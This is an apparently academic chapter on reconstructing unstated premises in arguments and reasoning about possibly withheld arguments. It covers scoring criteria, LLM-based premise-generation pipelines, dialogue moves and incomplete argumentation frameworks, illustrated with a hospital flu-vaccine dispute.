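Hunter's *Real Arguments Are Approximate Arguments* (2007) treats an enthymeme as a complete argument from which the speaker has dropped the premises he thinks the listener already shares. The listener restores premises from what she thinks they have in common. Black and Hunter's *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (2008) gives the same reason for the missing premises. If both people draw on the same knowledge, the listener recovers the argument the speaker had in mind.

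But neither can look up their shared knowledge, so each has to estimate it. Suppose the speaker of C assumes that the shot is meant to protect staff. His listener has just come from a meeting about infections among patients, and assumes that it is meant to protect patients. She therefore interprets C as being about patients, and replies that flu leaves the ward short of staff. He can't see what this has to do with masks. Each has reasoned correctly from what they believed was shared knowledge.

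Xydis gives a longer example in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), adapted from an American murder case, *Frazier v. Cupp*. Frazier tells the police that he spent the whole time at his cousin's block of flats and that his cousin can confirm it. A policeman answers, "Your cousin confessed." He means that the cousin has admitted to being asleep, so she cannot confirm anything. Frazier thinks she has told the police that he left her flat for a few minutes, so he replies that he was on the phone in the corridor, which is part of the building. This is a sound answer to an argument the policeman did not make, and it gives him a new detail about Frazier's movements.

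Shared knowledge often leaves several decodings open, so the listener needs a way to choose between them. *A Relevance-theoretic Framework for Constructing and Deconstructing Enthymemes* (2012), by Hunter and Black, takes one from relevance theory, an account of communication from linguistics in which an interpretation is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes and the less effort it takes to reach. C was a reply to B, according to which staff are much exposed to the virus. The staff reading answers B directly, while the patient reading needs the further assumption that exposure matters because infected staff go on to infect patients. The staff reading is therefore more relevant for most listeners. But the nurse who has just left the meeting about patients can reach the patient reading with less effort, so the same principle leads her to the wrong argument.

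### Scoring rival decodings

Ben-Naim, David and Hunter approach the choice from outside the conversation. They propose seven criteria and, for each, one or more measures that score a decoding from 0 to 1. Every premise and claim also has a reliability weight from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | What a good decoding does |
|---|---|
| Inference | Its premises entail the claim |
| Coherence | Its premises do not contradict each other or, in a more demanding version, the stated premises |
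| Minimality | It contains nothing that the claim does not need |
| Preservation | It keeps at least one stated premise, and the same claim |
| Similarity | It uses much of what the speaker said and adds little |
| Granularity | It adds as few premises as possible, or as many, depending on what the user wants |
| Stability | Its premises are about as reliable as its claim |

Their example is an argument that Bob is happy (weight 0.7) because he is wealthy (0.7), is a researcher (0.7), gives love to people (0.8) and receives love (0.9). One decoding keeps only the premise that he is a researcher and adds that researchers are generally happy (0.8). Another keeps the two premises about love and adds that giving and receiving love makes people happy (0.9).

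For similarity, let a be the number of premises that the enthymeme and the decoding share, b the number that only the enthymeme has, and c the number that only the decoding has. The score is

a / (a + xb + yc),

where x and y set the penalty for dropping and for adding premises. Ben-Naim and colleagues try several values. With a mild penalty of 1/8 for each, the researcher decoding gets 1/(1 + 3/8 + 1/8) = 0.67, because it keeps one stated premise, drops three and adds one. The love decoding keeps two, drops two and adds one, so it gets 2/(2 + 2/8 + 1/8) = 0.84. With a penalty of 2, the scores fall to 0.11 and 0.25.

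To measure stability, they compare the lowest weight among the decoding's premises with the weight of the claim. In one version, the score is 1 if the two weights are equal, falls linearly as the difference grows, and is 0 if they differ by 0.5 or more. The weakest premise in the researcher decoding has a weight of 0.7, the same as the claim, so the score is 1. In the love decoding, the weakest premise has a weight of 0.8, which differs from the claim's weight by 0.1, so the score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

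With a lenient set of measures, both decodings score 1 on the other five criteria. Averaging all seven scores puts the researcher decoding ahead, by 0.952 to 0.949, while multiplying them puts the love decoding ahead, by 0.674 to 0.667. A stricter set requires the weights to match exactly, so the love decoding scores 0 for inference and the researcher decoding wins under both methods. Whether a decoding passes a threshold depends just as much on the method. Under the strict set, averaging gives more than 0.5 to both of these decodings and to a third that even denies that Bob is a researcher, while multiplying gives none of them more than 0.06. Ben-Naim and colleagues suggest learning such settings from examples, which seems necessary because the logic gives no reason to prefer an average to a product.

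The mask argument shows a more basic limit. If all its premises have equal weights, the staff reading and the patient reading tie on all seven criteria, because each keeps the one stated premise, adds two rules, and entails the claim. Different weights could break the tie, but they measure how reliable a statement is in general, not whether this speaker had it in mind.

Both readings also score lower than the empty rule "if flu travels only through the air, staff do not need the shot", because they each add two premises and it adds only one. With a similarity penalty of 1, the empty rule scores 1/2 and each reading scores 1/3. A measure that rewards concise decodings, 1/(number of new premises + 1), gives the same scores. The opposite measure, which rewards detail, gives the empty rule 1/2 and each reading 2/3, so it is more useful for finding points of disagreement.

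The nurse who took C to be about protective clothing in general, including gloves, gets the worst result because she replaces the only stated premise. Her reading scores 0 for preservation, and 0 overall if the system multiplies its scores. This is reasonable if the aim is to recover what the speaker meant, but it would be a mistake if the aim is to find out why she does not see D as an attack on C, because her unfaithful reading is what explains her ratings.

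Pastor and Oostdijk narrow the choice in another way, by requiring the added rule to fit a recognised pattern of reasoning, known as an argumentation scheme. In one tweet from their collection, the writer concludes that a claim about the vaccine was not proven, on the grounds that Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the coronavirus, says so. The pattern here is that someone in a position to know about a subject asserts something about it, so it is true. Filling in the pattern produces the missing premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. This gives a reader something specific to dispute, unlike the empty rule "if Birx says so, it is true".

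### From sentences to logic: two pipelines

The criteria apply to decodings that somebody has already written in logic. In a staff consultation, people write sentences. Feng and Hunter connect the two with a pipeline in which a language model proposes the missing premises and a solver checks them:

1. **Propose.** The language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim and writes a chain of one, two or three short statements leading from one to the other. It also writes an unhelpful chain, which leads to a neutral or opposite conclusion.
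2. **Parse.** A parser from IBM turns every sentence into an abstract meaning representation, a graph of who does what to whom.
3. **Translate.** Another program turns each graph into a logical formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy)), where arg0 marks the one who acts and arg1 what the action concerns.
4. **Match.** People rarely use the same words twice, so the pipeline compares the parts of the claim with the parts of the premises. If two parts are close enough in meaning, it treats them as the same statement. "Tiger walking" and "tiger moving" have a similarity of 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6, and so they match. A separate model looks for contradictory parts, such as "tiger walking" and "tiger sleeping", and the pipeline treats these as a statement and its negation.
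5. **Check.** A solver tests whether the premises could be true and the claim false. If they could not, the premises entail the claim. If the premises and the claim cannot be true together, they contradict each other.

Feng and Hunter tested this on two collections. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) has arguments from online debates, each with one premise that correctly links the reason to the claim and one that does not. The Abductive Natural Language Inference dataset (ANLI) has pairs of events, each with a better and a worse explanation of how one event led to the other. In one item, Jane teaches piano and spent the morning with coffee and a book. The better explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table gives the share of the 250 items in each setting for which the pipeline correctly found that the claim followed.

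| Added premises | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated statement | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated statements | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated statements | 0.716 | 0.560 |

Longer chains help, but "it follows" was the right answer to every item in this table, so a program that always gave that answer would score 1. The F1-score is more informative because it combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. With three generated statements, the best F1 for recognising that a claim follows was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. The claim followed in half the items in this test, so always answering "it follows" would also have scored 0.67, but it would have scored 0 for recognising that a claim does not follow. The best scores for recognising that a claim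 does not follow were 0.75 on ANLI and 0.72 on ARCT, compared with 0.67 for always answering "it does not follow". Feng and Hunter chose the matching thresholds that gave the best result for each score separately, using the same items they tested on, so a single setting would probably do worse.

Adding the dataset's own premise, which is the right one by the dataset's standard, raised the share by only about two percentage points. The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so a claim usually follows when each of its parts matches something in the premises. A chain that a model wrote to end at the claim contains many more parts that could match, so I would not read the gain from longer chains as a sign that they are closer to what anybody meant.

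The parser also loses tense and the difference between singular and plural, because abstract meaning representation does not record them. For example, it cannot distinguish "the shot failed" from "the shot will fail". Feng and Hunter add that their method depends on the wording of the templates that turn formulas back into phrases for matching, and that they did not test other wordings.

Their other pipeline, in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), also covers attacks. It uses the Microtext corpus, 112 short argumentative texts divided into 576 segments, with expert labels for which segments support or attack others. Feng and Hunter treated support as entailment and attack as contradiction, added unrelated pairs as neutral, and drew 140 pairs of each kind. The pipeline is the same as before except for the language model's prompt,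 which now specifies whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim and requests one or six steps that show why. They discarded the last of the six because it often just repeated the claim.

Without added premises, the pipeline identified the right relation in about 43% of pairs, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding one premise raised this to about 51%. With longer chains, accuracy peaked at 55.5% at four steps and dropped slightly at five. The share of contradictions it found rose from 31% to 52%, and the share of entailments from 34% to 51%, so it still missed about half of each.

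These scores measure only how often the pipeline can confirm a relation that an expert has already found. The language model was given the correct relation before it wrote any premises, and neutral pairs received no added premises. In the hospital consultation, the system would have to discover whether "staff catch flu at home" attacks C, and as the two readings show, that depends on the premises it adds. If the system starts by assuming an attack, the model will write premises that produce one.

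### A complete argument may be someone else's

In one pair from the Microtext data, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour and the claim is that they are bad for handling our trash. The language model generated a single missing premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact. It also generated a longer chain that runs from poor decomposition through harmful gases, polluted air and damage to health to inadequate waste management. The longer chains gave better accuracy overall, but the writer may simply have disliked the smell, and would be surprised to have to defend a claim about public health.

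No score from either pipeline can detect this, because neither dataset records what the speaker had in mind. A dataset that does would also be hard to build. Pastor and Oostdijk had five trained annotators study 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration, with at least three annotators for each tweet. On whether a tweet left a premise or conclusion unstated, their agreement was 0.516 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding *what* is missing is harder. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study by Boltužić and Šnajder in which annotators wrote the missing premises in their own words, and their versions shared only 32% of their words.

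Pastor and Oostdijk kept the annotators' disagreements instead of settling them by vote. In preliminary experiments, they found that models trained on the disagreements could detect enthymemes better than models trained on the majority answer, with the largest gains on the tweets that annotators found hardest to agree on. A consultation system could likewise store several decodings of C, along with how many people favour each, but these would still only record how others read the speaker. A better language model than DeepSeek v3.2 would write more plausible premises and might get around the parser, but it would have no more access than the annotators to what a particular person was thinking.

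### Moves for asking the speaker

If the speaker is present, the system can ask for the missing premises. *Enthymemes in Dialogues* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2020) defines dialogue moves for this purpose. Its protocol covers unstated premises that support a statement, unstated conclusions that the statement supports, and misreadings of either.

| Move | What it does | Example in the flu dispute |
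|---|---|---|
| Why | Asks for a missing premise | Why would a mask suffice? |
| Because | Supplies it | Flu travels only through the air. |
| And so | Asks where a statement leads | Staff catch flu at home. So what? |
| Hence | Supplies the conclusion | So a mask at work is not enough. |
| What did you think I meant by | Asks for the listener's decoding | What did you think the mask was for? |
| Assumed | Gives that decoding | To stop staff catching flu. |
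| Meant | Corrects it | No, to stop them passing it on. |
| Agree | Confirms it | Yes, that was the point. |

"Why" resembles the general challenge to a commitment, but here it concerns one element of an argument. Earlier systems for enthymemes already had such a move, and some also let participants ask what follows from a statement. Xydis and colleagues added a way to recover from a misunderstanding. It is useful because the speaker can ask for the listener's version before defending his own. In the table, this question reveals at once that the objection about catching flu at home was aimed at the staff reading, while the speaker held the patient reading.

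Xydis, Hampson and colleagues (2022), in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, show how an unstated premise can affect the result if nobody asks about it. Alice says that she has found a job, so she can eat at a restaurant today. Bob replies that she cannot afford it, because she owes money. Alice says that she has made a deal with her creditors. When Bob asks her to explain, she says that she therefore need not pay her bills today. But Bob meant that she has to pay Kate back today, and nothing Alice has said conflicts with that. A program that builds its graph from the contents of their statements would find no attack on Bob's argument and would accept it, while anyone listening would think he had lost, because Alice had the last word.

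To bring the two results together, Xydis and colleagues also label the *moves*. A move is in if every reply to it is out, every move it supports is in, and every attack on it fails. An attack fails if it comes from a move that is out, or if there is an accepted question about whether it is an attack. Bob raises such a question about Alice's attack when he asks what she assumed. She says that she was thinking of bills, he corrects her, and her attack no longer counts. His argument is then in and her original claim is out, as in the graph of their full arguments.

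The labels of the moves agree with the labels of the arguments in the graph built from the contents of the dialogue, provided that the participants are honest and the dialogue is exhaustive. Honest participants attack only what they believe the other person meant and report their own meanings truthfully. In an exhaustive dialogue, anyone who can make a relevant move makes it. The result is sound and complete, meaning that the match holds in both directions, and it covers the grounded labelling and three others. The 2022 paper states this general result and illustrates it with the restaurant example, but leaves out the technical details. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards a Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Enthymemes* (2021), reports a similar match for a system with fewer kinds of expansion.

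This gives system builders some assurance that leaving things out for brevity need not distort the outcome, as long as people can ask about the gaps. It does not recover knowledge that nobody expresses. Hospital staff are also unlikely to hold an exhaustive dialogue about masks, so a practical system would have to be selective and ask the questions whose answers would change a label.

### Putting words in a speaker's mouth

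Many people will object that a system should not complete other people's arguments. Pastor and Oostdijk build on work on argumentation schemes by Walton and colleagues, who warn that anyone who attributes an unstated assumption to a speaker risks being accused of attacking a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to refute. If a hospital publishes C with the added premise that staff catch flu only at work, readers will attack a silly claim that C's author may never have believed.

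A defender of decoding can answer that everyone who reads C completes it somehow. Without an explicit decoding, readers do this silently and in different ways, and nobody can correct them. Explicit premises are also easier to criticise. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters largely let doubtful claims pass when the slogans only implied them, but resisted the same claims when they were stated outright. They also report Reboul's explanation that people more readily believe an unstated message they have worked out themselves because they feel it is their own.

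The usual compromise is to treat each decoding as provisional. The system shows the speaker its version as a guess and lets him deny that he meant it. The added premise becomes one of his commitments only if he agrees to it. I think this answers the objection when the speaker is there to reply, but some details are awkward to implement.

A speaker whose premise meets a strong objection may disavow it, saying he never meant it, and produce another. The 2020 protocol limits this by requiring a correction to repeat or extend the speaker's original words. The formal rule in the 2022 version requires only a complete argument that differs from the listener's, and otherwise assumes that speakers are honest. The 2020 rule is safer for a consultation. It would let the speaker of C switch from staff to patients, since "a mask suffices" fits both, but he could not claim to have been talking about the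 cost of the vaccine.

Agreement may be as unreliable. A speaker may accept a fluent completion of his sentence because it sounds better than what he had in mind, or because clicking "yes" is quicker than writing a correction. Showing him two or three decodings in random order, together with "none of these", would at least make him choose. In Xydis's handbook chapter, a speaker who hears the listener's version may only correct or confirm it, although he can end the dialogue after most other moves. A consultation should also let him decline to do either, since a correction may reveal what he left out on purpose.

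If the speaker is absent, as with old minutes or an anonymous comment, they cannot disavow a premise attributed to them. The system can still compute the labels under each plausible decoding and report any conclusion that holds under all of them. For the hospital's four arguments, it can label C out without attributing either decoding to its author. Where the decodings lead to different labels, it should record "undecided until we know what the mask was for".

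## Representing arguments that may exist but have not been shown

Filling in missing premises only works when a speaker has stated part of an argument. The nurse who ticked "disagree" and left the comment box empty stated none, but her ratings may still suggest that she holds an argument against B. The system can add that argument to the graph and mark it as possibly absent.

### Certain and uncertain elements

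An incomplete framework is a tuple (Args, Args?, att, att?). Args and att contain the arguments and attacks that certainly exist, while Args? and att? contain those that may or may not exist. A completion is an ordinary argument graph that includes all the certain arguments and any subset of the uncertain ones, along with every certain attack between the included arguments and any subset of the uncertain attacks between them. Each completion has its own grounded labelling.

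In the hospital dispute, A, B, C and D are certain because people have stated them. The nurse's possible argument X, that vaccinated staff on her ward fell ill as often as the rest last winter, is uncertain. The attack from X on B is certain, because X would count against B if she held it. There are two completions:

| Completion | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without X | in | out | in | out |
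| With X | in | out | out | in |

An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. A and B are possibly but not necessarily accepted. D is necessarily accepted, so it is safe to accept whether or not the nurse is withholding X. C is not possibly accepted. If the hospital only wants to know whether a mask is enough, it has no reason to ask the nurse about X.

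*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), by Mailly and Rossit, splits each of these notions in two, because some ways of evaluating a graph produce several acceptable sets of arguments, and an argument may belong to all of them or only some. The distinction makes no difference here because a graph has only one grounded labelling.

Attacks can be uncertain too. Some readers of the flu dialogue did not take D as a reason against C, so a cautious builder might move that attack to att?. With X also uncertain, there are four completions, and B is accepted only in the one where X is absent and D attacks C. As *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) points out, n uncertain elements give at most 2ⁿ completions. The number can be lower because an uncertain attack disappears if either of the arguments it connects is absent. Twenty uncertain elements can still produce about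 a million completions.

### Putting a number on a missing argument

Possible and necessary acceptance treat a far-fetched completion and a likely one alike. The constellation approach gives each possible graph a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that an argument is accepted is the total probability of the graphs in which it is in:

P(x is in) = the sum of P(G) over all graphs G whose grounded labelling makes x in.

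If the probability that the nurse holds X is 0.3, the graph with X has probability 0.3 and the graph without it has 0.7. A is accepted only in the graph with X, so it is accepted with probability 0.3. B is accepted with probability 0.7 and D with probability 1. These numbers measure the system's uncertainty about whether the nurse holds X, not degrees of belief in the arguments. A nurse who holds X may be quite sure that B is wrong, and the 0.7 does not mean that the shots are 70% likely to be a good idea.

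When more than one element is uncertain, their separate probabilities no longer determine the result. Suppose there is also a probability of 0.8 that the nurse sees D as an attack on C. B is in if she sees that attack and does not hold X. If the two are independent, the probability that B is in is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. But people who dismiss D may also be the ones with evidence against the shots. The probability ranges from 0.5, if the two groups are separate, to 0.7, if everyone who dismisses D has such evidence. Most builders will assume independence because it is convenient, but they should at least check how much the answer depends on it.

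The probability also depends on whose arguments the graph includes. If each of 40 employees independently has a 5% chance of holding an unanswered argument against B, the chance that at least one of them holds such an argument is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. B would therefore be likely to be accepted in a graph of one employee's arguments, but unlikely to be accepted in a graph that pooled everyone's.

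The best source for the number is a record of similar cases. In the flu experiment, about a quarter of the readers of the hospital dialogue had written down a reason that filled a gap in their own graph. This gives a rough starting point for a new participant, but not for one whose ratings have already failed the check. For her, the hospital would need to know what share of people with similar ratings had a further reason. If it asked 40 such people and 12 said they had one, it could use 0.3 for the next person. That estimate would probably be too low, because people with a private or tactical reason are the least likely to admit to it.

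Without such records, the probability is a guess, and the program's arithmetic will make it look like a measurement. It is then better to leave the probability out and report the possible labels, or to find the value at which the answer would change. B is more likely than A to be accepted as long as the probability of X is below 0.5. If everyone at the hospital agrees that it is well below 0.5, they don't need to argue about whether it is 0.1 or 0.3. Possible reasons that involve someone's health should not get individual probabilities, because an entry such as "allergy: 0.6" next to an employee's name is damaging whether or not it is right.

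### Deciding whether to ask

*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) calls an argument stable if it has the same label in every completion. D is stable because it is always in, and C because it is always out. Once the argument in question is stable, resolving the remaining uncertainties cannot change its label, so the system can stop asking about them.

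The Netherlands Police have used this idea since 2019 in a program that takes reports of online trade fraud. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose a citizen reports that an order has not arrived after three months. The program cannot yet conclude that this is fraud, because its rules also require that the citizen paid, so it asks about the payment. If the citizen did not pay, the program stops, because no further answer could make this a case of fraud. Otherwise, it asks about the web shop.

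When the argument is not stable, the system has to find out which uncertain elements matter. Odekerken, Borg and Bex call adding an uncertain element relevant to a label if the addition belongs to some minimal way of guaranteeing that label, and they define the relevance of removing an element in the same way. They also prove that a simpler test gives the same answer. Adding an element is relevant if all the other uncertain elements can be settled so that the label appears with this element but not without it. Removing it is relevant if they can be settled so that the label appears only without it.

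Suppose the hospital has three candidates for what staff may be holding back, and wants to know whether B is in:

| Candidate | Attacks | What helps B | Is this essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: Vaccinated staff fell ill as often as the rest | B | X is absent | Yes |
| Y: Staff pull their masks down to talk | C | Y is present | No, it matters only if Z is present |
| Z: Handwashing already stops flu spreading by touch | D | Z is absent | No, Y can make up for Z |

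B is in exactly when X is absent and either Z is absent or Y is present. All three candidates are therefore relevant, but the system should ask about X first, because if somebody holds X, B is out whatever the other answers are. If nobody holds X, the system should ask about Z. If nobody holds Z either, B is in. The system needs to ask about Y only if somebody holds Z. It should not start with Y, because neither answer would settle B on its own.

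The last column of the table uses an idea from Xiong and Zhang's *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025). They call an addition or removal *strongly* relevant if the desired result is impossible without it. They define this for sets of arguments but note that it can be adapted to single arguments, as in the table. The idea suits a consultation in which every question uses up some goodwill. If the nurse refuses to discuss X, the hospital cannot establish B by asking her colleagues about masks and handwashing instead.

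Xiong and Zhang mainly study whether a whole set of arguments counts as an acceptable position. Suppose the hospital wants to publish B and D together. The set {B, D} is admissible if B and D do not attack each other and, whenever another argument attacks either of them, B or D attacks it back. Using Xiong and Zhang's results for admissibility, the hospital could tell from the graph which uncertain arguments outside the set are worth ruling out. While the set's status is still open, these are the arguments that may attack a member and that no member certainly attacks back. X and Z meet this condition, but Y attacks only C, so the hospital can skip the question about masks.

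The answer changes if the hospital asks whether B and D are *exactly* the arguments that the grounded labelling accepts. Nothing attacks Y, so if Y were present it would also be accepted, and {B, D} would no longer be the complete list. Y is then relevant even though it does not undermine B or D. For a staff consultation, admissibility is usually the better test, since the hospital wants to defend its position and does not need to list every acceptable remark about masks.

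### How hard the checks are

Checking all the completions of a graph can be slow, although computing the grounded labels of a single graph is quick even when the graph is large. The table gives the main results for the grounded labelling.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Which label does B have in this graph? | P-complete |
| Does B have a given label in every completion? | coNP-complete |
| Could X make the difference to B's label? | NP-complete |
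| Could X make the difference to whether {B, D} is exactly the accepted set? | in NP, exact class unknown |
| Is ruling out X essential for {B, D} to be exactly the accepted set? | in P |

P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows moderately with the size of the input. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every input for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, but some answers to them are easy to verify. One completion with a different label proves that B is not stable, and one way of settling the other doubts can prove that X is relevant. The difficulty is in finding such an example or making sure that none exists.

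Other ways of evaluating the graph can be even harder to compute. Under the preferred semantics, which selects the largest defensible sets of arguments, some versions of the relevance problem are complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, two levels above NP. But Xiong and Zhang's test for admissible sets is in P, so a builder who can choose which problem the system solves may avoid much of the computation.

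These are worst cases, and a small consultation never reaches them. The three candidates above give eight completions, which a program can check one by one in an instant. For larger graphs, Odekerken's *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* provides algorithms that identify the relevant elements.

Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues tested programs that work with rules and premises instead of whole arguments, a setting where deciding relevance is harder in theory. The police rule set has 43 rules and 60 statements, 30 of which the program can ask about. On 351 test cases built from it, checking the stability of every statement took about 0.1 seconds. Deciding whether one particular answer was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most, which is fast enough for a conversation. On artificial rule sets with 150 statements, the relevance program finished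 only 13 of 75 cases within the ten-minute limit. Checking stability was much faster, averaging one second with 5,000 statements when no rule had priority over another.

An earlier approximate method for stability misclassified 69 of 1,689 cases from the police data. It never labelled an unstable statement as stable, so its mistakes would only have led to unnecessary questions. This is the better kind of mistake in a consultation, although people who are asked too many unnecessary questions may stop answering.

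### Missing premises, rules and preferences

People withhold facts and assumptions more often than finished arguments, and a single fact can support several arguments. If the nurse has seen the ward figures, she can argue both that the shots do not protect staff and that the money would be better spent on more nurses. Both arguments appear only when she discloses the figures. An incomplete framework that lists the two arguments as separately uncertain has four completions, two of which are impossible because they contain one argument without the other.

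*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) proves that plain incomplete frameworks cannot avoid this problem. In the paper's example, p is a known premise, the rule "if p, then presumably q" is uncertain, and the rule "if q, then presumably r" is certain. The arguments for q and r both exist if the uncertain rule holds, and neither exists otherwise. A plain incomplete framework would have to mark both arguments as uncertain, which would also allow a completion that contains the argument for q but not the one for r.

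The solution is to add dependencies, which are conditions that a completion has to satisfy:

- **IMPLY:** if all the arguments in one set are present, at least one argument in another set is present too.
- **OR:** at least one argument in a set is present.
- **NAND:** the arguments in a set are not all present together.

A framework with all three can single out any set of its completions. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel show that IMPLY alone is enough for uncertain rules, if its condition can contain several arguments. Two arguments may each use a different uncertain rule while a third needs both rules, so anyone who has the first two arguments can also construct the third. The 2026 paper corrects an earlier version of the result, which allowed only one argument in the condition.

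OR is useful when the silent nurse confirms that she has a reason against B but does not say what it is. The hospital can think of two candidates: X, about the ward figures, and V, that she once reacted badly to a flu shot. If X and V are listed separately, one possible completion contains neither, and B is in. The condition OR({X, V}) removes that completion, and in the three that remain, B is out and A is in. The system can conclude that her rejection of B fits her own reasons without finding out which of them she has. This holds for a list of any length, as long as every candidate attacks B and nothing attacks the candidates. It does not show whether her reason would still hold if a colleague answered it.

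NAND rules out combinations. An argument that begins "I have never had a flu shot" cannot belong to the same person as V.

Ignoring the structure of arguments can also lead a system to request information that cannot change its conclusion. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues describe a web shop that claims to be old and has a page on the review site Trustpilot, but few good reviews. If it registered recently, it is suspect because it is lying about its age. If it did not, it is suspect because an established shop should have more reviews. The shop is suspect either way, so its registration date does not matter. But in an abstract framework the result still appears open, because a recent registration would defeat the argument from the lack of reviews. The framework cannot represent that the same fact also creates another argument for suspicion.

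The same paper gives an example in which a fact wrongly counts as relevant in an abstract framework. A traveller has to make a long journey in April by train or bicycle. Snow would rule out the bicycle, which seems to favour the train, so under the abstract framework the traveller should wait for the weather forecast. But snow usually cancels the trains too, so the forecast cannot make the train a justified choice.

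Participants may also leave their priorities unstated. Two people can know the same arguments for and against the shot and disagree about which are stronger. In ASPIC+, the structured model introduced earlier, a weaker argument may fail to defeat a stronger one, so not knowing the priorities can mean not knowing which attacks succeed. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) gives the example of two arguments with opposite conclusions and an unknown order of strength. Either each defeats the other or only one succeeds, so at least one attack always remains. A framework that treats the two attacks as independently uncertain also allows a completion with neither attack, in which both conclusions stand.

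An OR condition on the two attacks fixes this case, but Yuste-Ginel shows that neither OR conditions nor simple IMPLY conditions are sufficient for every set of priorities. The full range of dependencies is sufficient. Builders will probably find it easier to store the premises, rules and priorities and generate the possible graphs from them. Writing the dependencies by hand is error-prone because a single new premise may affect dozens of them.

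### Who is aware of which argument

An incomplete framework describes what one observer does not know. It does not record that the nurse knows whether she holds X, that the hospital's manager does not know this, or that the nurse knows that the manager does not know. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, can represent all three facts.

The usual construction starts with a universal graph of all the arguments anyone might know, like the one Caminada and Sakama use. A state specifies which of those arguments each person is aware of. Each person considers certain states possible and believes whatever is true in all of them. The simplest model of the hospital has two states, one in which the nurse is aware of A to D and one in which she is also aware of X. The manager considers both possible. He therefore believes that she has grounds to accept D, which is labelled "in" in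 both states, but he has no settled belief about whether she has grounds to accept B.

Dynamic versions of the logic also model what happens when somebody shares an argument. If the nurse writes X in the comment box, everybody who reads it discards the state in which she is not aware of X. If she tells only the hospital's doctor, the manager does not discard that state, but the doctor does. The manager may still know that the two have talked, and so know that the doctor now knows whether the nurse has such an argument.

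Epistemic logic is more precise, but reasoning about beliefs about beliefs takes more computation, and somebody has to supply those beliefs. A staff consultation rarely needs them. They matter more when people choose what to say based on what they think others know, although a simpler opponent model can often handle that. Epistemic logic also still needs a list of arguments, because a person in these models can usually be aware only of arguments already in the universal graph.

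### Reasons that nobody has listed

All of these methods start from a list of things that may be missing. In the police program, the list is a fixed set of statements that the program can ask about. This is reasonable for trade fraud, where the law and years of similar reports show which facts matter. A staff consultation has no such list. Suppose the hospital lists only Y as an uncertain argument, but the nurse knows that this year's vaccine spent a night outside the refrigerator. B is then in under every completion, and the system reports that B is stable. This is correct given the list, but the list omits the possibility that the vaccine is spoiled.

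Adding a candidate to the list keeps all the old completions and creates new ones, so it can make a stable argument unstable but cannot make an unstable one stable. If the hospital collects a hundred conceivable objections from staff, textbooks and language models, it will miss fewer real objections, but very few arguments will remain stable.

One way to allow for any unseen argument is to give each known argument a generic unknown attacker. In the flu dispute, this adds four uncertain arguments, one against each of A, B, C and D, with nothing attacking them. There are now 16 completions. B and D are no longer safe, because each is out whenever its unknown attacker is present. C, which was out before, is in if D's unknown attacker is present and C's is absent. Likewise, A is in if B's unknown attacker is present and A's is absent. As a result, all four arguments are possibly accepted and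 none is necessarily accepted.

The same problem arises for any argument in any graph, not only in the flu example. If an argument's unknown attacker is present, the argument is out. If that attacker is absent and the unknown attackers of all the argument's stated attackers are present, the stated attackers are out and the argument is in. The only exception is an argument that attacks itself, which can never be in. A well-supported argument and a silly one therefore get the same verdict, "possibly but not necessarily accepted", regardless of what was said in the discussion.

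Assigning probabilities to the unknown attackers restores some of the differences. The table shows how likely each argument is to be accepted if every unknown attacker is present with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Probability of each unknown attacker | D | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

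At 0.1, the results are close to the original labels, but at 0.5 no argument has a better than even chance of being accepted. The outcome depends heavily on a number for which there can be hardly any evidence, since it measures how often people hold arguments that nobody has thought of. The method is also unfair to whoever made the stated arguments, because they cannot answer an objection that has no content. Giving the unknown attackers unknown attackers of their own would only raise the same problem for the new attackers.

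Relevance loses less of its usefulness than stability does when the generic attackers are added. An unknown objection to A still cannot affect B, because A does not attack B. B can be in only if an unknown objection to B itself is ruled out, but an unknown objection to D does no harm if there is also one to C. The system can still identify its most useful open question, which is whether anything else counts against B.

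A more selective version adds an unknown attacker only where a participant's ratings fail the check, which for the nurse is only at B. This gives the two-completion graph from the start of the section, except that X now stands for any argument against B, including the one about the refrigerator. This version still misses participants who have an unstated argument but whose ratings pass the check.

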